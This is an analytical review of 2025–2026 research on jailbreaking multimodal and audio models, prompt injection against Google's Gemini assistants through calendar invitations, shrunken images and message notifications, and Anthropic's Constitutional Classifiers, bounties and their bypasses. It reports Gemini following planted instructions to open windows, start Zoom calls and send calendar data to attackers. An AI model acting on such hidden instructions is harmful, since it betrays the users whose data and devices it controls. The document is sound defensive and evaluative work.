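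Three models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer was a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Only full compliance, meaning clear and usable help with the task, counted as a success. Each answer received the majority rating, or the lowest rating if all three differed. The judges agreed unanimously in 84.3% of 3,975 cases, and their disagreements were rarely about whether the model had refused or fully complied. The scoring has two weaknesses. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and an appendix on text replacement gives a looser rule that counts partial compliance as a success.

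### Where pictures did better, and where text did

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests (65) and the textual cipher on 10.7% (17). The difference was greatest for cybercrime, where the visual cipher succeeded on 24 of 33 requests and the textual cipher on two. The table gives the success rates for all six models in per cent, with the visual cipher first.

| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
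|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 4.1 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 8.1 | 13.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 13.2 / 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5 / 89.3 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 52.2 / 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 / 15.1 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 6.3 / no result |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 87.4 / 84.9 | 41.1 / 39.0 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 38.4 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 86.2 / 86.8 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

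GPT-5.2 resisted these attacks well, and 11 of its 13 failures on the visual cipher involved requests for misinformation. It complied with none of the chemical and biological requests in the four tests or their text versions, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that companies defend biology most heavily. One of its other failures was a list of common programming tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which would add very little to what a search engine offers.

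Azulay and colleagues call their finding a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent in a picture. They describe the failure as systematic, but the text version of the attack succeeded more often than the image version in 12 of the 23 matched comparisons, though by only a single request in two of those. Text did better in all five comparisons that used riddles, and on Haiku 4.5 written riddles succeeded almost three times as often as visual ones.

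The researchers attribute the riddle results to misunderstanding. When they took the most permissive outcome for each request, the share of misunderstandings on Haiku 4.5 rose from 25.0% with written riddles to 60.0% with visual ones, while full compliance fell from 40.4% to 13.9%. An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model both works out the request and agrees to it:

P(harmful answer) = P(understands) × P(answers, given that it understands)

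A low success rate can therefore result from a model's trouble reading images as well as from good safety training. Excluding the responses that the judges marked as misunderstandings gives a rough estimate of the effect of safety training. Across all attempts with the cipher, Haiku 4.5 fully complied in 21.5% of the remaining cases with pictures and 3.9% with text. With the riddles, it complied in 16.8% with pictures and 35.3% with text. The estimate is crude because a model may refuse a puzzle without having solved it. But it suggests that pictures weakened Haiku's refusals in the cipher test, and that misunderstanding explains most, though perhaps not all, of why picture riddles succeeded less often than text riddles.

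Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% of requests to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a counterexample to their warning that such attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting pictures. The warning could still prove right, but a more capable model can also be better at detecting a puzzle's purpose, as OpenAI's o1 was with its coded question.

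The researchers also looked inside an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, for the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. Activity along it was strongest for openly harmful text, weaker for openly harmful pictures, and much weaker when a harmless object had replaced the harmful one. The difference between the first two is the most direct sign of a gap, since neither involves a puzzle. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, words for dangerous objects remained likely in the later stages of processing even after the replacement, so the model seemed to infer the danger from the scene. The researchers call this work preliminary, and it covers only one family of models.

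*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) found that using a picture as well as text made no reliable difference to how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four models tested. Experienced testers wrote 363 harmful scenarios, each in a version with text alone and a version with text and a picture. Panels of nine people rated the answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 11.6% of the time with text alone and 10.9% with a picture. The rates for GPT-5 were 17.7% and 18.6%. Pixtral Large, from the French company Mistral, did clearly worse with text alone.

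In 211 of the 363 scenarios, however, the harmful part was still in the text and the picture was harmless. Such pictures do little to test safety training, so the study is weaker evidence about requests whose harmful part appears only in the picture. Ford and colleagues also found that role play and other tricks of wording worked less well in Mexican Spanish than in English, while openly harmful pictures worked better.

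The two studies suggest that refusals learned from text sometimes fail to carry over to images, and that a company can't tell from text tests alone where this will happen. They don't show a general weakness to images. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the visual cipher about as well as the textual one, but was more than twice as likely to comply when a picture, rather than a sentence, supplied the missing object or word.

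### Reported success rates above 90%

Some papers from 2026 report that image attacks almost always work. *Beyond Visual Safety* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 98.2% against GPT-5, in a version the paper dates to 12 January 2026. The researchers used 110 requests, all of which GPT-5 had refused when asked plainly, and two judging models that agreed on every case. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a prohibited picture, such as a gory or pornographic one. The result is serious for the safeguards on image generation, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 would explain how to make a weapon 98% of the time. The success rate was 95.5% against the other model they tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dates from 2024.

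Zhang and colleagues report a 98.0% success rate for their pixel attack on Gemma 3, a small open model that they attacked with full access to its internals. The same method succeeded less than half as often on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The visual cipher's 97.5% success rate on Gemini 3 Flash is better evidence, because it comes from a test of a commercial model with 159 requests and three judges. The rate was 90.6% even on the first attempt. But the text version reached 89.3% within five attempts, so the result mainly shows that this model was easy to get past with any kind of cipher.

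In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) report success rates of around 80% on a larger test. They trained one AI system to attack others and to improve its strategy by studying its failures. It succeeded on 78.9% of 1,680 requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while three older attacks with fixed picture layouts succeeded on only about 4%. The requests again included financial and legal advice. A single model judged the answers, and a score of four out of five was enough to count as a success. The results need some caution because the paper gives two different overall rates for GPT-4o, 81.0% and 82.0%, and its results for FigStep are identical for GPT-4o and Gemini in all 13 subjects, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the gap between the fixed attacks and the one that learns is probably too large to be an accident of scoring. A model's low rate against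 an old, published attack is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a new one.

### Speech

Some systems turn spoken requests into text, which the language model then processes as if the user had typed it. Others feed the sound through an audio encoder, much as a vision encoder handles a picture, so the model also receives the speaker's tone and accent. Using an audio encoder could open the same kind of safety gap as pictures do.

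*AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio models, replayed voice jailbreaks that other researchers had published against GPT-4o. GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% of them, and a system that transcribed speech before passing it to GPT-4o refused 98.9%. Preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 53.3% and 28.9%. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have fixed this weakness after the jailbreaks were published, so GPT-4o's high refusal rates are not good evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks.

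Jailbreaks can also succeed more often when they are spoken rather than written. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) delivered the same jailbreak as text and as speech. On GPT-4o Realtime, a version built for live conversation, speech raised the success rate from 44.4% to 57.9% on one set of requests and from 40.0% to 66.7% on another. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the increase ranged from 2.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the set. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, was slightly more resistant to speech than to text.

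*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that sound itself matters, because it kept the words the same and changed only the tone of voice. On GPT-4o, the altered tone succeeded in 15 of 95 cases (15.8%), compared with about 2% for control recordings of the same words. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded 21.2% of the time. The transcripts would have been identical, so checking them could not have distinguished the recordings. The samples are small and the models fairly old, but the design rules out the wording as an explanation.

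Attacks that use meaningless sounds have transferred between models about as poorly as those that use patterns of pixels. Background noise that strengthened attacks on Qwen2 Audio had no effect on Gemini, according to *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*. Speech alone is not a very effective disguise for a harmful request. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of ten open models, harmful requests spoken plainly succeeded 7.1% of the time, and that placing them in a plausible story worked much better. A filter on the incoming speech caught the plain requests but was weaker against the disguised ones.

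### Checking the answer instead of the request

Input filters have a similar problem with images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes combinations of text and image that get past safety checks that would have worked on either one alone. To catch these, a small, fast classifier would have to interpret the text and image together as well as the model does.

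A filter that checks the model's answer does not have to decode the request. The harmful answers in the study by Azulay and colleagues were in ordinary language, however strange the request, because that is the kind of answer an attacker wants. The researchers gave the models' replies to the visual cipher to Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open text classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most of the replies that complied and few of the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's warning about weak monitoring models applies less here because the classifier reads plain text that the stronger model has already decoded.

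The 40.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is the share of requests for which the model wrote a harmful answer at least once in five attempts. A good output filter in a finished product would keep many of those answers from reaching the user, but a business that builds its own service on the same model without such a filter would have less protection. Outsiders often can't tell whether a filter is affecting their results. Ford and colleagues reached all their models through the companies' programming interfaces and could not see what moderation, if any, operated behind them.

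The researchers tried the filter on only one of their four tests, and it missed some harmful answers, which they attributed partly to the classifier's small size and partly to mistakes by their own judges. The filter rarely flagged refusals, but that is an easy standard to meet. A company would also need to know how often it blocks harmless answers about chemistry or computer security, where false positives are most likely.

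A text filter also doesn't work when the output is an image. It would have caught none of the prohibited images that Yu and colleagues obtained from GPT-5. Catching those requires a classifier that examines the finished image, which OpenAI already uses in ChatGPT's image generator.

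## Instructions hidden in content that users give Gemini

Two groups of researchers tested Google's Gemini assistants in 2025 for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the assistant reads for its user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair put the instructions in calendar invitations and emails (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). The security company Trail of Bits put them in pictures (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

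### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A calendar program can store a meeting titled "Delete all events" without deleting anything, because it never treats titles as commands. A language model doesn't separate data from commands so firmly. It receives the company's system prompt, the user's question and the email the user asked about as one long sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but how much weight the model gives them depends on its training.

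Removing every instruction from the email wouldn't work either, because ordinary emails often contain them too. A user who asks what to prepare for Friday's meeting wants the assistant to find the organiser's instructions, and a user who says "deal with this" wants it to carry some of them out.

A planted instruction could do more harm in Gemini than in a chatbot that only writes text, which might give the user a false or abusive answer. Gemini could also read mail and files, change the calendar, control appliances through Google Home and, on Android phones, open other apps. A central model planned each task and assigned parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar. As a precaution, Google let only the central model start an agent and kept each agent's working material private. But the central model still received the calendar agent's output. If that output included an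 instruction planted in an invitation, the central model might start the Google Home agent to carry it out, so an attacker could operate the victim's heating just by sending an invitation.

Training a model to refuse dangerous topics does little to prevent prompt injection, because the hidden instructions can request actions that are acceptable when the user asks for them, such as opening a window or deleting an appointment. A model that refuses every question about weapons could still send a stranger the user's calendar. Banning the account doesn't help, since it belongs to the victim. Someone attempting a jailbreak knows what they are doing and reads each refusal, whereas the person who could lose money or privacy in a prompt injection usually doesn't know that an attack is under way.

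### What Gemini did and what users could see

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini on their own accounts, through its website, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Typically, the user asked about upcoming events and Gemini read a meeting title that contained planted instructions. In several tests Gemini did nothing unusual until the user thanked it. It then turned on the boiler, opened the windows, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. In other tests it deleted an appointment, recommended a crowdfunding project the attacker chose, or opened a web page that revealed the phone's location. It also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

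A user would notice a Zoom call starting or an assistant reading out abuse, but might not connect either with an invitation. A missing appointment is easier to overlook, and the investment tip looked like Gemini's own advice. The researchers count 14 attacks, but they did not demonstrate all of them themselves. They relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for disinformation, and they describe phishing and a self-spreading email worm as extensions of attacks that had worked.

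Instructions hidden in pictures were even harder for users to notice. Many AI systems shrink large images before the model receives them, and Trail of Bits made images whose hidden text became readable only after shrinking. In the main demonstration, a user uploaded one of these images to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for programmers, which was connected to the user's other apps through Zapier. Gemini then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user saw only a harmless-looking picture, with no preview of the smaller version.

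Gemini CLI also didn't ask for permission, because the default Zapier configuration that Trail of Bits used approved every action automatically. The theft depended on that setting as well as on the picture, but unsafe defaults were a recurring problem with this tool. Ars Technica reported in *Flaw in Gemini CLI coding tool* that within 48 hours of the tool's release in June 2025, researchers at the security firm Tracebit had made it secretly send sensitive data to an attacker's server while it was running in another default configuration.

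Trail of Bits got hidden instructions through to Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. One of them, Google's Vertex AI Studio, displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from the shrunken one, so even a user who checked the image carefully would not have seen the version the model used.

### How serious the risk was

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that the car industry uses to rate security risks. They scored each attack's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. For most of the attacks, their description gives:

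(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, and the researchers don't report how often repeated attempts succeeded. An attacker needed little more than a laptop and the victim's email address, although some users' calendar settings would have blocked invitations from strangers. A spouse, a boss or a former friend could often get past those settings.

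Based on impact and likelihood, the researchers rated four attacks as critical (streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails and the worm), two as very high and four as high. Those ten are 71% of the 14 attacks, though the paper gives the share as 73%.

The researchers estimated that a combination of defences would lower the worst ratings to medium, but they did not test the defences. The estimate assumes that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised computers, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Under those assumptions, the likelihood score falls to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". The estimate is fragile because one more point on any of the six factors would raise the score to 1.33 and return the most harmful attacks to a high rating.

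Trail of Bits gave no formal rating, but concluded that the image weakness was widespread and extended far beyond the products it had tested.

Criminals have since begun to try prompt injection on real targets. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. The discovery shows that attackers consider the method worth trying, but not how many victims there have been.

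### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond before they published. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working accounts.

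Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains how these measures fit together. When a user asks about emails or files, classifiers check the material first, and Gemini can leave out a suspicious item or withhold the whole answer. Google also surrounds the material with reminders for the model to do what the user asked and ignore other instructions. If a dangerous link still reaches the answer, the software removes it and leaves a note saying so. Users get a notice when a defence stops an attack, which helps them learn about the danger, but they get no notice of attacks that the defences miss.

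Google has not treated every report of hidden instructions as a flaw it should fix. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company dismissed a warning about invisible text in emails and calendar invitations. Google called the attack social engineering, meaning that it worked by deceiving a person, and left users responsible for avoiding it. This is hard to defend, because users can learn to distrust a suspicious message but not text they can't see.

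The Trail of Bits post reports no changes by Google. It recommends that companies limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, show users exactly what the model will receive. Its main recommendation is that text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

### Approval without understanding

Confirmation steps can stop an attack even when the model follows the hidden instructions. If Gemini asks "Delete these three events?" and the user never wanted to delete anything, the user can say no. But this works only if the question makes clear what will happen.

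Or Yair, who co-wrote the invitation study, found a way round Google's new protections with colleagues at the security company SafeBreach. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that the attack arrived through notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. When a user asked Gemini to read messages aloud, it processed some content that it did not speak. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* explains that the conversation as the user understood it then differed from what Gemini's security check was evaluating, so Gemini could treat an action as authorised when the user had not knowingly approved it. The danger was greatest for people who couldn't look at the screen, such as drivers.

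The researchers could again control home devices and start Zoom calls. They could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, where it would affect later conversations. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google improved its classifiers that November. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. The researchers bypassed Google's first round of fixes within months, so Nassi and colleagues seem to have been too optimistic about how hard such defences would be to beat, although Google's defences differed from the combination they had rated.

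Asking for approval more often wouldn't necessarily help. A user who has to confirm every small step will probably stop reading the questions.

### Ranking instructions and limiting actions

Companies can also train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. The bookshop's assistant, for example, should put the shop's rules first and the customer's request second. It can report what a book review says, but should never follow instructions in it. Google does something close to this, which it calls model hardening. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes training Gemini on examples of attacks so that it ignores commands inside emails and documents while still doing what the user asked. This addresses the cause more directly than teaching refusals does. But the ranking is learned behaviour, so it may fail on unfamiliar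 wording, just as safety training does. An attacker can also write text that claims to come from the user.

Fixed limits on actions don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Nassi and colleagues proposed that once an assistant has read outside material, it should not be able to start another agent or app without the user's consent. They also suggested running a request twice, with and without the outside material, and asking the user to confirm if the actions differ. If a request to read out the week's events opened a window only when the outside material was included, the difference would expose the attack.

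These limits make the assistant less useful. Someone may want Gemini to find a meeting link in an email and join the call, which is almost exactly what the Zoom attack made it do. A strict rule would block both, and a rule that requires confirmation still depends on the user understanding the question. Users can reduce the damage by disconnecting services that the assistant doesn't need, but Nassi and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't rely on this, since most users aren't security experts.

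Google now has central rules for confirmations, links and the sequences of tools that Gemini may use. According to Gavish, staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears. Gavish writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Success rates in 2026

A model's resistance to hidden instructions depends heavily on its task. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding test, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

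The 78.6% is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent, which suggests that almost every attempt failed in some scenarios while attempts succeeded easily in others. A user's risk depends less on the average than on whether they regularly use the assistant for tasks like those in the vulnerable scenarios.

Newer models do better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to the model's responses in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0%, but those attacks were probably different, so the higher rates in June don't show that Anthropic's models have become more vulnerable. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so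 far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which also tested OpenAI's models.

Gavish gives no comparable figures for Gemini. Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defence switched on and off, and Gavish writes that model hardening has lowered the attacks' success rate without making Gemini less efficient at ordinary work. Without the rates, someone deciding whether to connect Gemini to their email can't tell how much risk remains.

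## Anthropic's input and output classifiers

To stop jailbreaks, as opposed to prompt injections, a company can check both what the user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, and a year later Anthropic published a successor that needs much less compute.

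### From a list of rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, contrasts recipes for mustard with recipes for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed subjects essential, because without it the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

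Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples written mostly by language models. A model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests on every subject in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rewords this material and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples from it.

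Anthropic uses these examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads only the answer. Because the output classifier can't see a code set up in the request, Anthropic also trains the input classifier to block users who try to agree on one with the model.

Assistants display their answers as they write them, so the output classifier can't wait until the end. After each token it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far:

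*p*ₜ = P(whole answer is harmful, given the first *t* tokens)

If *p*ₜ rises above a set threshold, the software stops the answer, and the stop cannot be undone even if the next sentence would have been harmless. As training continues, Sharma and colleagues therefore grade the classifier increasingly on its highest estimate so far in the text, so that a single false alarm counts against it however harmless the rest is.

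### Why a second reader helps

A classifier has no competing objectives, because it only has to sort text. A customer with a good story may persuade the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer, but a colleague who checks every outgoing message only has to spot the name. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025), CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, described a jailbreak that used an imaginary scenario and affected several companies' services. A scenario like that changes what the model will write, but a classifier can still recognise instructions for making a weapon.

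The attacker now has to succeed three times with the same attempt:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(request passes) × P(model answers, given that) × P(answer passes, given both)

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer of defense by replaying a sample of requests from people who had tried to break the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because the testers had often changed their questions so much that the answers contained little of the forbidden detail. These rates don't apply to jailbreaks in general, but on this sample the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did.

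Weak filters are still a problem. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with disguised requests that the models could decode but the filters could not. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives, but larger classifiers also cost more to run on every message.

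### The bounty for breaking the prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours in total. Anthropic usually cites the low end of the estimate's range, "more than 3,000 hours".

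The testers had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer by counting how many technical details it shared with answers from a Claude model that had not been trained to refuse. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's answers. The testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

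None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no single report passed on more than five. Under this requirement, no tester passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. FAR.AI's threshold is more than three quarters of the questions, which would be eight out of ten here, and some of the nine best reports may have reached it at the lower level of detail. But their answers were probably less useful than the scores suggest, because testers often succeeded by asking a milder version of the question or by getting a very long answer that happened to include enough of the listed details.

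The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks so much will stop many attacks along with the harmless requests, so the bounty tested whether the idea could work rather than testing a commercially viable product.

Imperfect protection can still matter a great deal if an attacker needs help with many steps, as OpenAI also supposes. Based on the best tester's results, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all *n* steps is then 0.6ⁿ, or about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten.

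The formula is meant only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In the bounty, jailbreaks succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. The protection is better than the formula suggests if a novice can't do the best-defended step without help, and worse if the novice can look that step up elsewhere.

### A version fit for use

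Anthropic then built new classifiers from a smaller model, lengthened the list of allowed subjects and reset the thresholds. The main version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 5,681 of which used techniques they had kept out of the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The 86% applies only to attacks already known to be capable of working, because the researchers had first discarded attempts that failed on a model not trained to refuse.

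The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A version whose rules covered all four kinds of weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the 0.38-point increase was small partly because those classifiers covered only one subject.

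In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, Alex Robey, who developed a different defence against jailbreaks, said that evaluations on this scale are rare. He still recommended protecting a model with several overlapping defences.

### The public challenge

A fixed collection of attacks can't adapt to the defence, so in February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. Anthropic bases its main results on the 339 who got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

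Four entrants cleared all eight questions, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline because that entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the method for some of the others. The remaining two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

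The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice could otherwise learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas with a real product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. But a real attacker might have more than a week and a stronger motive than a $20,000 prize. The challenge showed that the classifiers make a universal jailbreak slow to find, even for several hundred capable people, but don't prevent one.

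### The 2026 version

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bug bounty to the classifiers that guarded its new Claude Opus 4 model, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could break a request into pieces that looked harmless separately. They could also get answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier was not given.

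Such disguises also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Because the first attack lowered the score much less than the second, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that weaken the model even less.

Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers had a smaller classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The smaller classifier could flag more exchanges than necessary, because a false alarm led to a second check instead of a refusal.

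In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that scores the numbers inside Claude while it writes. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in the same kind of internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already calculated those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

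Training a probe on unfinished answers is difficult. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph about glassware, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it as equally likely to be either. The researchers instead gave most weight to the parts of each answer that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the shared opening had little effect. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

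The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

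| Design | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires roughly 1% additional compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

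The gain in accuracy is less certain. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025 for a filter on chemical weapons alone. Compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the fall is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. The 0.05% is also an average over all of Claude's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists are probably refused more often than average.

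The evidence on jailbreaks rests on very few events. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably better than the first, but one jailbreak is too little evidence to conclude that the final system is better than the two designs in between. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments during the testing.

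In 1,736 hours of testing the final system, no tester found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Bounty hunters who attacked the two-classifier design found none either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Watching patterns instead of single requests

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute had got past the strongest safeguards in commercial use. The institute's summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries and against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 for about $210.

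Those prices don't include most of the work. The institute's researchers spent months developing the attack, and someone at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The institute has withheld the code and some details. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from suspension, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many blocked requests. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets.

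Even so, the attack shows the limits of judging each request on its own. If a blocked request has no consequences, an attacker can keep trying until something works. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would solve this and recommends systems that look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is hard to miss in a company's records, even if no single query stands out.

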